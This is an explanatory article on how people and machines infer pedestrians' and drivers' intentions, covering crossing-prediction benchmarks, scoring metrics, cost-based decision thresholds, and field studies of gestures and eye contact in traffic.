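# How well machines infer what nearby people intend: evidence from pedestrians, drivers and assistants

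## What it means to infer an intention

Inferring an intention means using what one can see of a person to work out what they have decided to try to do. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. A driver does it when easing off as someone nears the kerb, and a pedestrian does it when stepping out because a car seems to be slowing. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier traffic research and lists one driver's false assumption that another will yield among the key factors behind fatal crashes at intersections.

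Engineers want automated cars to make the same guesses, and software assistants face a similar problem when a short request leaves the user's aim unclear. Traffic is convenient for studying this problem because cameras can record thousands of encounters and what happened next. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted 17 public datasets for the task in *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes*. In almost all the pedestrian datasets, the label is only whether the person crosses.

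### Goal, intention, action and path

A woman walks up to the kerb opposite a pharmacy, waits while cars go by, then turns round and walks back the way she came. Her goal is the outcome she wants, which is to have her medicine. Her intention is what she has decided to try to do to achieve it, which is to cross the street. Her actions are the walking, standing and turning that anyone on the pavement could see. Her path is only her position at each moment.

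Video shows her path and, with decent recognition software, her actions. Her goal and intention still have to be guessed, and there is more than one possible explanation for her turning back. Perhaps the traffic was too heavy and she is heading for the lights fifty metres up the road, in which case she still intends to cross. Or she may have left her prescription at home, in which case she still wants the medicine but no longer intends to cross today. The two paths could be identical until she reaches the lights.

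Intention is also more than wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits the philosopher Michael Bratman with stressing that it involves commitment, so someone who intends to cross a road has stopped deliberating about whether to. People can also fail to do what they intend. A person can be crossing the road, in the ordinary sense of the words, when a car hits her just as she leaves the kerb. A system that judged that she intended to cross may therefore have been right, even though she never reached the other side.

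In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) found that the literature uses "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally often, and that with few exceptions both mean predicting actions. They define intention as a present state of mind that nobody can observe directly, whereas a crossing is a future event that anybody can observe. In their example, a person who wants to reach a store across the road will use a signalled crossing or find a gap in the traffic, and the intention to cross stays the same unless the errand changes. They treat "intention" and "goal" as near synonyms here, which blurs the difference between wanting something from the store and having decided to cross the road for it. The older usage persists in *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026), a night-time benchmark for "crossing intention prediction" whose labels record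 whether people crossed.

### Cues and signals

A cue is any observable feature that carries information about an intention, whether or not anyone meant it to. The woman's turned head is a cue, and so is her weight shifting onto her front foot. A signal is a cue that someone gives on purpose to inform someone else, such as a wave or a flash of the headlights. If she starts rummaging in her bag, a driver may reasonably conclude that she won't step out yet, but she has not signalled anything.

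Traffic psychologists also distinguish explicit communication, by deliberate signals, from implicit communication, by the way one moves. Markkula and colleagues point out that there is no clear-cut, objective way to establish whether a road user has a given intention or is aware of giving information, so they classify behaviour by its effects, not its purpose. They define implicit communication as behaviour that changes a road user's own movement or perception and that others can also read as a message, such as slowing down to yield or looking towards another road user. Explicit communication, such as hand gestures, lights and the horn, informs others without changing one's own movement or perception.

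The distinction between signals and cues is separate from the one between explicit and implicit communication. A driver who brakes early so that a pedestrian will notice is communicating implicitly, but the braking is a signal because the driver intends it as one. A driver who brakes for a pothole gives the pedestrian only a cue, and a misleading one. Automated cars have fewer ways to communicate implicitly, because their sensors mostly do not turn towards what they perceive, as a person's head and eyes do.

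Uncertainty about intentions affects even how people describe an encounter. Markkula and colleagues imagine a pedestrian looking at a phone while approaching the road. A driver who sees this may conclude that both of them will soon want to use the same part of the road. The pedestrian, who has not seen the car, is unaware of any conflict. A bystander who suspects that the pedestrian has noticed the car and intends to stop would judge the situation differently from both.

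### The prediction task and its scores

In the standard version of the task, a system receives a short stretch of video from the ego vehicle, the one that carries the camera and has to decide what to do. This stretch is the observation window, and the prediction horizon is how far ahead in time the system must predict. *ESIA* (2026) has a window of about half a second and a horizon of one to two seconds, and it estimates the probability that each pedestrian in view will cross. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 to 28 metres over that horizon.

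Other systems predict where the person will be. The system in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) uses 1.6 seconds of motion to predict the next 2.4 seconds, as twelve positions a fifth of a second apart. A single path can be a poor prediction when a person might do either of two very different things. Motion forecasting, the general task of predicting where road users will go, therefore usually produces several paths, each with a probability, such as 60% that the woman stays at the kerb, 30% that she crosses and 10% that she turns back.

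Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross is easier in benchmarks than in traffic in one respect. Rasouli and Kotseruba cut their samples so that each observation ends between one and three seconds before the pedestrian starts to cross, or before the last frame in which the pedestrian is visible if they don't cross. In traffic, a car's prediction system has no advance information about when a crossing will start, or whether one will.

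Suppose 100 pedestrians appear in a test and 20 of them cross. A predictor names 15 people as crossers and is right about 10.

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 85%.
- Precision is the share of the predicted crossers who did cross, here 10 of 15, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of the actual crossers whom the predictor caught, here 10 of 20, or 50%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which sits close to the lower of the two, here 57%.
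- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-crosser. Coin-tossing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Accuracy needs the most caution, because most pedestrians near a road do not step in front of the car. Always answering "not crossing" would score 80% in the invented test. The score for always giving the most common answer is called the majority baseline, and it can be high on real data too. Of the 4,317 test samples that Rasouli and Kotseruba took from JAAD, a widely used set of dashcam clips, 3,548 show no crossing, so a program that always answered "not crossing" would have 82% accuracy but zero recall. Smaller gaps between the scores are common. For example, ChatGPT scored 79% for accuracy and 64% for F1 on Takken and You's night-time clips.

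AUC avoids that trap, but it depends only on how a predictor ranks people. Halving every probability a model gives leaves its AUC unchanged, even though the model will then never give anyone a probability above 50%. *MTF-Net* (2026), another crossing predictor, reports an AUC score as a check on its "probabilistic confidence", which AUC can't measure.

### Where the right answers come from

All these scores compare predictions with a ground truth, the answer that researchers treat as correct. For intentions, the ground truth can be what the person went on to do, what observers believed the person wanted, or what the person reports having intended.

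Conduct is the easiest evidence to collect and the least open to argument, but it records actions. How much it can differ from intention depends on how researchers define the label. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026), which draws on recordings of people walking among automated shuttles in virtual reality, bases its "intention" label on walking speed. The label is "cross" if the person moves faster than a set threshold for most of the next second, and "yield" otherwise. Someone who is determined to cross but pauses for a second to let a shuttle pass is therefore labeled "yield".

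Observers' beliefs come closer to the idea of intention. For *PIE*, a collection of dashcam video from Toronto, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) had several hundred people watch clips and rate whether a pedestrian wanted to cross. Two of the same researchers later wrote that the labels are "not ground truth per se" but a probabilistic estimate. They also refused to use the intention labels in JAAD, where annotators had marked every bystander as not intending to cross and everyone else as intending to. Timing is a further problem, since the annotators of *PSI* (2021), another set of driving videos, often agreed that a pedestrian's intention had changed during an encounter but picked different moments for the change.

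In Rasouli and Kotseruba's Toronto test samples, the speed of the camera car affected what pedestrians did much more than what viewers thought they intended. When the car was standing still, 79% of the samples ended with the pedestrian crossing in front of it. When it was moving faster than 30 km/h, fewer than 4% did. The share of samples in which viewers thought the pedestrian intended to cross fell only from 88% to 74%. The two sets of samples come from partly different moments, so the comparison is rough, but the gap arises because whether a person crosses in front of a car depends on the car. A pedestrian who wants to cross but lets the car pass and walks over behind it is recorded as a non-crosser.

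The remaining method is to ask people what they intend. Rasouli and colleagues considered this infeasible for street video, since someone would have to interview the people filmed and also watch what they did after the car had gone by. Questionnaire researchers ask about imagined streets instead. *Wait or cross?* (2026) includes a table of such studies, among them an Australian survey of 493 people about crossing in risky situations and a Chinese one in which 589 people answered after watching virtual video. At least outside traffic, people often don't do what they say they intend to do. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* cites meta-analyses in which roughly half of people failed to follow through on a declared health intention. That figure should not be applied to crossing a road, which is a very different commitment from deciding to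 exercise more. Asking people afterwards has another weakness, because the woman who turned back may tell an interviewer that she was never really going to cross.

Sometimes the only way to know what someone intends is to ask them. Rasouli and colleagues describe someone at a bus stop who steps into the road to see whether the bus is coming. Software that tracks people's paths may misclassify this as the start of a crossing, and their human viewers also had trouble telling people waiting for a bus from people waiting to cross.

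When a system's predictions are scored against what people did, a high score is good evidence that it can forecast movement, which may be all a car needs, but weak evidence that it has understood what those people wanted.

### When a guess is good enough to act on

Suppose a system guesses that something is true and could take an action that pays off only if the guess is right. Call the probability that it is right p. Acting on a right guess gains B and acting on a wrong one costs C, both measured against not acting. Over many such cases, acting brings on average

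p × B − (1 − p) × C.

Acting is worthwhile when this is above zero, that is, when p × B is greater than C − p × C. Moving the last term across gives p × (B + C) > C, and so the rule is to act when

p > C / (B + C).

If B and C are equal, the threshold is one half. *MTF-Net* uses that threshold in its evaluation, counting anyone with a crossing probability above 0.5 as crossing. This is harmless for scoring, but using it to decide when to brake would imply that a needless slowdown is as bad as failing to slow for someone who steps out.

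Suppose the woman at the kerb has a 10% chance of stepping out. Slowing down loses one second if she stays. If she steps out, having slowed spares everyone an emergency stop, a benefit set at 20 seconds for this example. So C is 1, B is 20, and the threshold for slowing is 1/21, or about 5%. The car does well to slow, even though a guess that she will cross would be wrong nine times in ten, because slowing gains an average of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1, or 1.1 seconds per encounter.

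Suppose a second car meets her and keeps its speed on the guess that she will stay. This guess is right 90% of the time. But driving on gains 1 second if she stays and loses 20 if she doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that she stays is above 20/21, about 95%. At 90%, the car loses 1.1 seconds per encounter on average. If researchers scored the two guesses for accuracy, the second car would get 90% and the first 10%.

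The rule assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the cases a system rates at 10% turn out that way. If only 2% of the pedestrians rated at 10% cross, slowing for each of them loses more than it gains. AUC, accuracy and F1 do not measure calibration.

The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that is 70% sure its user wants to accept an invitation. Drafting the acceptance might save the user a minute if the guess is right and waste five seconds on deleting it if the guess is wrong, so drafting is worthwhile if the assistant is more than about 8% sure. Sending it unasked might save the same minute but lead to ten minutes of apologies, which raises the threshold to about 91%. At 70%, the assistant should write the draft but not send it.

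Real choices usually include more than acting or doing nothing. A car can slow slightly and look again half a second later, and an assistant can ask the user, and either may be the better choice. B and C can also fall on different people. In the email example, the user would save the minute and also make most of the apologies if the assistant guessed wrong. On the street, the people in the car save the second, while the woman on foot bears most of the danger of a wrong guess.

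## How drivers and pedestrians signal to each other: 701 observed encounters

Pedestrians can rarely ask an approaching driver what he intends to do. The driver handbooks of California and Arizona tell them to make eye contact instead. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) quote this advice in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* and report what people did on six real streets. They wanted to know whether a driverless car needs a substitute for a driver's waves and nods.

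### How the observers coded an encounter

The sites were an intersection in Leeds, one in Athens, and four places in Munich: an intersection, a traffic island, a spot where people jaywalk, and a zebra crossing. The speed limit was 50 km/h, apart from one road at the Munich intersection. Drivers had priority everywhere except at the zebra crossing.

Two observers stood far enough away not to influence anyone. They picked the next pedestrian who seemed about to cross while a vehicle was approaching, and followed the encounter from when the person was two to five metres from the kerb until they reached the other side. One observer watched the pedestrian and the other watched the driver, and they described what they saw into a voice recorder. Afterwards they entered their observations together in an app that offered 99 types of event. The team merged these into 20 for the analysis. For example,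 "waved hand", "raised hand sideward" and "raised hand in front" all became a hand gesture by the pedestrian.

The team recorded 989 observations and excluded 288 in which the two parties never approached the same space at about the same time, leaving 701. After a week of piloting, they had dropped the category "clearly made eye contact" because observers could not establish it with certainty. They did not observe at rush hour, when it was too hard to follow two particular people.

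### Honks, flashes and waves

No drivers honked, and two flashed their lights, one in Leeds and one in Athens. Observers could see the driver's hands in 475 encounters, and 19 of those drivers (4%) gestured. Of 700 pedestrians, 38 (5%) gestured.

| Site | Encounters | Pedestrians who gestured | Drivers who gestured, of those whose hands were visible | Vehicles that slowed for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
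| Leeds intersection | 200 | 8 | 3 of 138 | 59 (30%) |
| Athens intersection | 211 | 9 | 5 of 168 | 36 (17%) |
| Munich intersection | 107 | 4 | 5 of 50 | 23 (21%) |
| Munich traffic island | 87 | 9 | 3 of 53 | 10 (11%) |
| Munich jaywalking spot | 25 | 0 | none visible | 0 |
| Munich zebra crossing | 71 | 8 | 3 of 66 | 52 (73%) |

Pedestrians at the traffic island and the zebra crossing made 17 of the 38 pedestrian gestures, although they were less than a quarter of the pedestrians observed. The counts don't distinguish gestures by meaning, and some may have been thanks.

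A third researcher interviewed 144 people who had just crossed at the three intersections. They mostly said they had relied on the vehicle's speed and distance. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver, and 27% overall said they had used eye contact to show that they meant to cross.

Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, coded video of busy places where people had to negotiate and also describe explicit communication as "rare to non-existent". *On-site observation of driver-pedestrian interaction at zebra crossings in Urban settings* (Sucha, 2015) seems to contradict both studies, reporting that 84% of pedestrians sought eye contact with the driver in 1,584 observations at four zebra crossings in the Czech city of Olomouc.

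The contradiction mostly disappears when the categories are matched. In Olomouc, 4% of pedestrians and 5% of drivers waved, which is almost exactly what Lee and colleagues found. The 84% figure from Olomouc counts looking as communication. Lee and colleagues did not, but they recorded that 620 of 697 pedestrians (89%) looked towards the approaching vehicle or its driver.

### Looking for eye contact and getting it

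A pedestrian who looks towards a driver may not be able to see them. For *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues photographed a car from a pedestrian's eye height at six distances between 5 and 30 metres, in nine kinds of light. The driver looked ahead in some pictures and at the camera in others, and in some the driver's seat was empty. The researchers asked 180 people online whether they could see a driver, and another 180 whether they could see where the driver was looking.

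Viewers mostly could not see whether there was a driver in the car or make out the driver's gaze. They chose "I can't see" in 71% of the answers about the driver's presence and 87% of those about gaze. At 15 metres, 91% could not make out the gaze, and at 25 metres, 90% could not tell whether anyone was in the car. Viewers who did give a judgement about the gaze were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

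At 25 mph a car covers 30 metres in 2.7 seconds, less time than most people want before they step out. AlAdawy and colleagues combine their results with older data on the gaps pedestrians accept, and conclude that more than 99% would have started to cross before they could see the driver. This is an inference, since nobody watched those pedestrians start to cross. It also assumes that the car keeps coming at the speed limit, so it is of little use for a car that has slowed to a stop a few metres away. Even at that distance pedestrians may not see the driver well, as 60% of viewers could not make out the driver's gaze at 5 metres.

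Before the test, 79% of participants believed that pedestrians can make eye contact through a windscreen. After viewing twelve pictures, 53% still did. AlAdawy and colleagues suspect that people look at a car, see it slow down, and conclude that their look stopped it.

### What a pedestrian's look does to the driver

A driver can see a pedestrian much more easily than the pedestrian can see the driver. In an experiment published in 2015 by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier, four students waited at French pedestrian crossings and either stared at each approaching driver's face or looked just above the driver's head. Of the 2,560 drivers, about 68% of those stared at stopped, compared with 55% of the others.

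The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings*, a summary for general readers, reports that 55% of drivers did *not* stop, which would make the effect nearly twice as large. This looks like a mistake. *Conditions that influence drivers' …*, another account of the experiment, reports that 55.1% stopped. The summary's other figures also suggest that 55% is the share who stopped. It reports that 65% of drivers stopped for women and 58% for men, which average 61.5%, about midway between 55% and 68%.

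Ren, Jiang and Wang (2016), in *Analysis of the Influence of Pedestrians' eye Contact on Drivers' Comfort Boundary*, ran a similar test on 3,000 drivers in Beijing, on a road with a 40 km/h limit. A student stood at the roadside and either tried to catch the driver's eye or looked over the car. The team used marks every five metres to work out where each car began to slow. About a quarter of drivers began slowing at least 30 metres away when the student looked over the car, and nearly half did when the student looked at them. The median time to collision when braking began was 3.24 seconds in the first case and 3.48 seconds in the second. Hardly any drivers stopped in either condition, which is reasonable because the student never crossed.

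An older experiment by Katz and colleagues, *An Experimental Study of Driver and Pedestrian Interaction during the Crossing Conflict* (1975), found the opposite. In 960 trials at two sites, trained pedestrians began an ordinary crossing in front of unsuspecting drivers. Drivers slowed or stopped more when the pedestrian did *not* look at the vehicle.

The most likely explanation is that the same look means different things depending on what the rest of the body is doing. A pedestrian who stands at the kerb and stares is asking to be let across, while one who glances at the car when already walking has shown that he knows it is there, so the driver can leave some of the work of avoiding a collision to him. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments varied both gaze and body movement at once, but Czech drivers have given a similar account. In focus groups that Sucha held for *Road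 users' strategies and communication* (2014), they said that one reason they don't give way is that the pedestrian has looked and noticed the car. The same paper cites a Swedish review in which almost no driver yielded to a pedestrian who only stopped at a zebra crossing and looked, while 31% stopped or slowed for one who looked, put a foot on the road and made a hand sign.

The driver's eyes, if visible, can also matter to the pedestrian. Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, showed 1,835 people animated videos of a car approaching at 13 km/h and asked them to hold down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. Eye contact from the driver raised the share holding the key from 31% to 50%. The car's motion had a larger effect. The conditions were favourable for eye contact because the car was slow, the view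 was zoomed in and the driver turned his whole head.

### How a pedestrian reads an approaching car

Pedestrians mostly can't see the driver's face, so they have to judge by the car. They first need its time-to-arrival, which is its distance from them divided by its current speed. The longer the time-to-arrival, the more likely people are to cross.

Pedestrians do not judge a car's time-to-arrival perfectly. Several studies have found that, at the same time-to-arrival, they are more willing to cross in front of a faster car. A car four seconds away is 67 metres off at 60 km/h but only 22 metres off at 20 km/h, so distance seems to influence them too. This error is dangerous because the faster car does more harm and leaves less time to correct a mistake.

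Pedestrians behave differently when the car may be giving way. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) lists the established findings. Pedestrians often take a low approach speed as a sign of yielding, especially when the car is close, and they set off earlier for a car that stops well short of the crossing. They also accept smaller gaps the longer they have waited, and some start to cross and then retreat. Drivers can encourage pedestrians to set off earlier by braking harder and stopping farther from the crossing than they need to, which *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) calls "short-stopping".

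The leading account of how these impressions turn into a decision is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists first developed for simple laboratory choices. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. In each short interval dt, the total D changes by

dD = v dt + σ dW,

where v, the drift, is the average rate at which evidence for crossing builds up, and σ dW is a random jolt. When D reaches an upper boundary the person crosses, and when it reaches a lower one the person decides to wait. A cautious person has boundaries that are further apart and so takes longer. In the crossing version the drift changes from moment to moment as the car comes closer. One common form is

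drift = α × (time-to-arrival × (1 + β × speed) − θ).

Here θ is the point where the evidence is balanced, α sets how fast evidence accumulates, and β lets a faster car look more inviting.

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the noise and the effect of speed. α is 1, θ is 4 seconds, and the boundaries are at +1.5 and −1.5. A woman sees a car 83 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h, which will reach her in 6 seconds. Evidence for crossing builds at 2 units per second at first, then more slowly as the car approaches. The total reaches 1.5 after one second, and she starts to cross.

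If the car is 5 seconds away when she looks up, the total evidence for crossing rises to only 0.5 after one second and then falls. After three seconds it reaches −1.5 and she decides to wait, with the car now 2 seconds away. Suppose instead that the driver starts braking as she looks up, at a little under 3 metres per second squared and then more gently, so that the car stays 5 seconds away. The total then grows by 1 every second, and she steps out after a second and a half, although the driver has not waved or flashed the lights and she has not seen the driver's face. With the noise added back in, some people in each case would decide the other way, which is how the model accounts for people differing in the same situation.

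Theisen, Schießl and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrians' road-crossing decisions*, tested this on 135 people, who watched videos of cars approaching at 20, 40 or 60 km/h from 2 to 8 seconds away and pressed one key to cross or another to wait. The researchers estimated the drift separately for each combination of speed and time-to-arrival, and found that it rose with time-to-arrival, as the theory predicts. They then compared these estimates with models that use a single formula for all the combinations. On some criteria the separate estimates scored better even after a penalty for their many extra parameters, so the right formula is still unknown.

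*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation models to traffic. In one, researchers fitted a model to crossings in front of yielding cars, some of which had an external display announcing that they would stop. The display acted like a fixed addition to the evidence. In another, an accumulation model reused without refitting matched the data in fewer conditions than a simpler model with a perceptual threshold. Accumulation models describe well how people time their crossings, but they are not clearly the best models for it. Of the 28 publications, 23 have at least one of the reviewers as a co-author.

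### Formal and informal rules

People can also tell from movement which rule the other person is following, and they predict each other less well when they follow different rules. Some of these rules are informal, meaning shared expectations about who goes first that are not in the traffic code. Sucha (2014) traces the idea of informal rules to Lurie, who argued in 1968 that traffic has both formal and informal rules, and to Helmers and Åberg, who held that informal rules develop where the formal rule does not suit the design of the road. Björklund's 2005 dissertation covers informal rules and irritation among drivers.

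Drivers often don't give way at zebra crossings, even though the law gives pedestrians priority. In Olomouc, 36% of drivers did not yield, 47% slowed down and only 17% stopped. Swedish studies from the 1990s found that between 4% and 30% of drivers gave way, while 67% of Swedish drivers surveyed at the time said they did so "very often" or "always". A pedestrian or machine that predicted drivers' behaviour from the traffic code or from what drivers say would often be wrong.

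Drivers can use their speed to enforce an informal rule. Várhelyi found that three out of four drivers who met a pedestrian at a zebra crossing kept their speed or sped up. They were fastest 40 to 50 metres before the crossing, and faster there than drivers who met nobody. He called this "signalling by speed". The Czech drivers also said that you make a pedestrian wait by not slowing down or by speeding up. If drivers mean this as a message, it is a signal in the strict sense, and a count of honks and waves will miss it.

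The meaning of a signal also depends on the country. According to work by Färber cited in *Road user interactions in a shared space setting* (Uttley, Lee and colleagues, 2020), the horn expresses anger in some countries but is often a friendly greeting in China, and drivers in southern Europe may sound it while accelerating into a gap in traffic. Lee's team heard no horns, even in Athens, but found that 85% of pedestrians in Leeds slowed or stopped at the kerb before crossing, compared with 56% in Athens. Athenians were also more likely to say that they used eye contact to show they were about to cross. The intersections differed too, so culture may not be the reason for these differences. Wang and colleagues treat local habits as something to learn in each place, and they fine-tune their simulated pedestrian to match the traffic around it.

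### Whether a machine can ignore rare signals

Lee and colleagues conclude that automated vehicles may have only a limited need for explicit communication on faster urban roads. About 95% of pedestrians make no gestures. A machine could safely ignore the few gestures that do occur if they were scattered at random, but not if people mostly gesture when movement has failed to settle who goes first.

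Uttley and colleagues studied a place where signalling should be more common, a railway station car park in Leeds with no clear priority and vehicles mostly below 25 km/h. They used a similar app in the same winter as the street study, so the nearest comparison is with the Leeds intersection. In the car park, 17% of pedestrians (11 of 66) and 12% of drivers whose hands were visible (6 of 52) gestured, compared with 4% of pedestrians and 2% of drivers at the intersection. The counts are small, but they point clearly towards more signalling where priority is unclear.

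Looking mattered in the car park as well. Drivers slowed without stopping for 15 of the 23 pedestrians who did not look towards them, but for only 12 of the 43 who did. When a pedestrian looked towards them, drivers were more likely either to drive on or to stop completely, perhaps because the look helped them decide.

Pedestrians might not be able to judge a driver's intention from the car's movement alone. At the Leeds intersection, 13 vehicles stopped for the pedestrian and 53 stopped for other traffic. The two can look much alike from the kerb, so a pedestrian who took every stationary car as an invitation to cross would often be wrong. A wave from the driver would make the reason for stopping clear. The drift-diffusion model in its simplest form has the same weakness, because a stopped car has no finite time-to-arrival and evidence for crossing builds up quickly whatever the driver stopped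 for.

The evidence that gestures are concentrated in uncertain encounters is weaker than it looks. Uttley and colleagues say the gestures tended to be thanks or indications of right of way, and thanks come too late to help anyone predict what the other person will do. Neither study reports whether the individual encounters with gestures were the uncertain ones, so their data only allow a comparison between places. Of the six sites, pedestrians were most likely to gesture at the traffic island and the zebra crossing in Munich, but the zebra crossing was also the only site where the rule gave pedestrians priority.

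A rare signal can still be valuable if it changes the decision. Suppose an automated car and a pedestrian have both stopped, and from her posture the car estimates a 70% chance that she will let it pass. Using the earlier figures, driving on gains one second if she stays and loses 20 if she steps out, so the car should go only if it is more than 95% sure that she will stay. At 70%, going would lose 5.3 seconds on average. If she waves the car through and the estimate rises to 98%, going would gain about 0.6 seconds on average. A car that cannot tell a wave from other hand movements would keep waiting.

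## How well people judge whether a pedestrian will cross

Drivers constantly guess what pedestrians are about to do but rarely learn whether they were right. A driver who slows for a man looking for a taxi, for example, never finds out that he had no plan to cross. To measure how well people guess, researchers show them video of real pedestrians, stop it before the outcome and ask what they think will happen. The results provide a human baseline for judging machines. They may slightly underestimate human drivers, because someone watching a clip can't slow down and see how the pedestrian responds.

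### 1,842 pedestrians in Toronto

Rasouli and colleagues ran a large test of this kind to produce the intention labels for PIE, their collection of dashcam footage from Toronto. They cut one clip for each of 1,842 pedestrians near the road. Each clip showed about three seconds of footage and usually ended 1.5 to 3 seconds before the encounter. The first and last frames froze for four seconds, with a red arrow over the pedestrian. After watching once, viewers answered "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale from a definite no to a definite yes.

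Five people aged 27 to 62 watched all 1,842 clips in a laboratory. The team then collected ten more answers per clip through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They accepted only residents of Canada and the United States, so that everybody would know the local road rules. In total, more than 700 people gave 27,630 answers. The team averaged the answers for each pedestrian and rounded the average to a yes or a no.

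| Viewers' verdict | Crossed in front of the car | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to cross | 512 | 898 | 1,410 |
| Does not want to cross | 2 | 430 | 432 |

Viewers failed to predict the crossing for only 2 of the 514 pedestrians who crossed in front of the car. Missing a crosser is the dangerous mistake, and Rasouli and colleagues call the number reassuring. The viewers did much better than chance, since about 28% of all the pedestrians crossed, and 432 "no" answers given at random would have missed about 120 of them. But the viewers also answered "yes" for 77% of the pedestrians, and answering "yes" more often reduces the number of missed crossers.

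Only 36% of the people who seemed to viewers to want to cross did so in front of the car. Treated as predictions of crossing, the viewers' judgments were right 51% of the time, while always answering no would have been right 72% of the time. This comparison is unfair to the viewers, who weren't asked to predict crossing. Many of the 898 people who seemed to want to cross but didn't do so in front of the car presumably let it pass and crossed behind it.

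In the earlier example, it was worth the car slowing for anyone with more than about a 5% chance of stepping out. Pedestrians the viewers expected to cross stepped out 36% of the time, and those they didn't expect to cross did so about 0.5% of the time. On average, then, the viewers' judgements correctly separated the people the car should slow for from the rest. But that average covers very different situations, because hardly anybody stepped out in front of a car going faster than 30 km/h.

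### Agreement among the viewers

Rasouli and colleagues could not ask the pedestrians, so they measured how closely the viewers agreed with one another. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings due to differences between the clips rather than between the viewers. It was 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The average answers of the two groups had a correlation of 0.90. In nearly 17% of the clips, 14 of the 15 viewers picked the same point on the scale.

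The two high coefficients describe the average verdict of a whole panel, five people in the laboratory and ten online, and averages are steadier than individuals. The standard formula for getting from a panel back to one of its members is

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R),

where R is the panel's coefficient and k is the number of people on it. For the laboratory this gives 0.97 / (5 − 4 × 0.97), or 0.87. For the online viewers it gives 0.93 / (10 − 9 × 0.93), or 0.57. One online viewer was a fairly noisy judge, and the 0.93 owes a lot to having ten of them.

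Agreement like this means that the viewers were responding to something in the clips, but they could still all have been wrong, because they saw the same three seconds and had much the same experience of streets. If a woman stands at the kerb facing the road because a friend is about to pick her up, all fifteen viewers may well wrongly agree that she wants to cross. Averaging their judgments removes errors that differ from viewer to viewer, but not shared errors like this one.

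The footage could also reveal errors only among the noes. If a pedestrian crossed, a no was wrong, unless she made up her mind after the clip ended. But people who want to cross often don't, so the footage can't show that a yes was wrong. The 2 known errors are therefore out of 432 noes, and nobody knows how many of the 1,410 yeses were wrong.

In Takken and You's night-time test, five people predicted whether pedestrians would step out. In a clip from Buenos Aires, a pedestrian came out from behind a large object, moving fast towards the road. All five viewers predicted that the pedestrian would cross, but the pedestrian stopped at the last moment. The viewers may still have judged the intention correctly, if the pedestrian stopped because they saw the car.

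The Toronto viewers were least sure about distracted people, such as those standing at the kerb or already a step into the road while busy with a phone or another person. They were also less sure when there was a bus stop close to the crossing. Rasouli and colleagues put such borderline cases at about 3% of the clips, and only 10 clips averaged exactly 3, the middle of the scale. An average of 3 can mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the viewers were sure of one answer and half of the other, and a car would need to distinguish these cases.

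### Judging the same pedestrian from moment to moment

Someone looking at a phone by the kerb may want to cross eventually without being about to. *PSI* argues that the Toronto question doesn't distinguish between the two. It borrows a distinction that goes back to Bratman, between future-directed intentions, such as a plan to get to the other side at some point, and present-directed ones, which lead straight to action. A pedestrian who meets a car usually still plans to cross, but their readiness to step out can come and go within seconds, which a single answer about a single moment can't record.

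The *PSI* team therefore asked a narrower question, whether the pedestrian intended to cross this car's path, at this spot, before the car got there, and they asked it about every frame. Their clips came from a project that recorded the road ahead of 110 ordinary drivers' cars for a year. In over 3,000 of the more than 70,000 encounters with pedestrians, there was a moment when the car and the pedestrian would have collided if both had kept their speed and direction. The team randomly chose 196 of these, each 15 seconds long. Seventy-four people with US driving licences, aged 19 to 77, annotated the videos, with 9 to 24 people on each. They marked every point where their estimate changed between "cross", "not cross" and "not sure", and wrote down why.

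In 58% of the scenes, on average, less than 20% of the annotators disagreed with the most popular answer. But in more than 30% of the cases, there was a moment when no answer had the support of even half of them. The two teams measured agreement differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the near-unanimity in Toronto now looks less general. The narrower question may be harder. The selection of clips also makes *PSI* harder, because each one contains a possible collision, whereas the Toronto set includes many people who were just standing on the pavement.

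*Human Cognition Models to Inspire AVs in Interaction Scenes*, a web page about the same project from the Intelligent Cognitive Ergonomics Lab, follows one annotator through one encounter. A pedestrian who looks like a child stands between two lanes of a busy road. At the first frame, the annotator is not sure what he will do. At five seconds, the car ahead has stopped but traffic is still coming the other way, and the annotator answers "not cross". At seven seconds, the pedestrian is moving back and forth and the cars have slowed, so the annotator switches to "cross". At 8.7 seconds, the opposite lanes are empty and he runs across them, away from the annotator's car, and the annotator switches back to "not cross".

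The child presumably wanted to cross the street the whole time, so the answer to the Toronto question would always have been yes. The annotator's answer changed three times in under nine seconds, and each change was reasonable given what was in view. Only the annotator's changing answer was useful to the driver of that car. *When Do They Cross?* (2025) makes a related criticism, that many prediction models assume pedestrians' actions directly reflect their intentions.

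### What gives a pedestrian away

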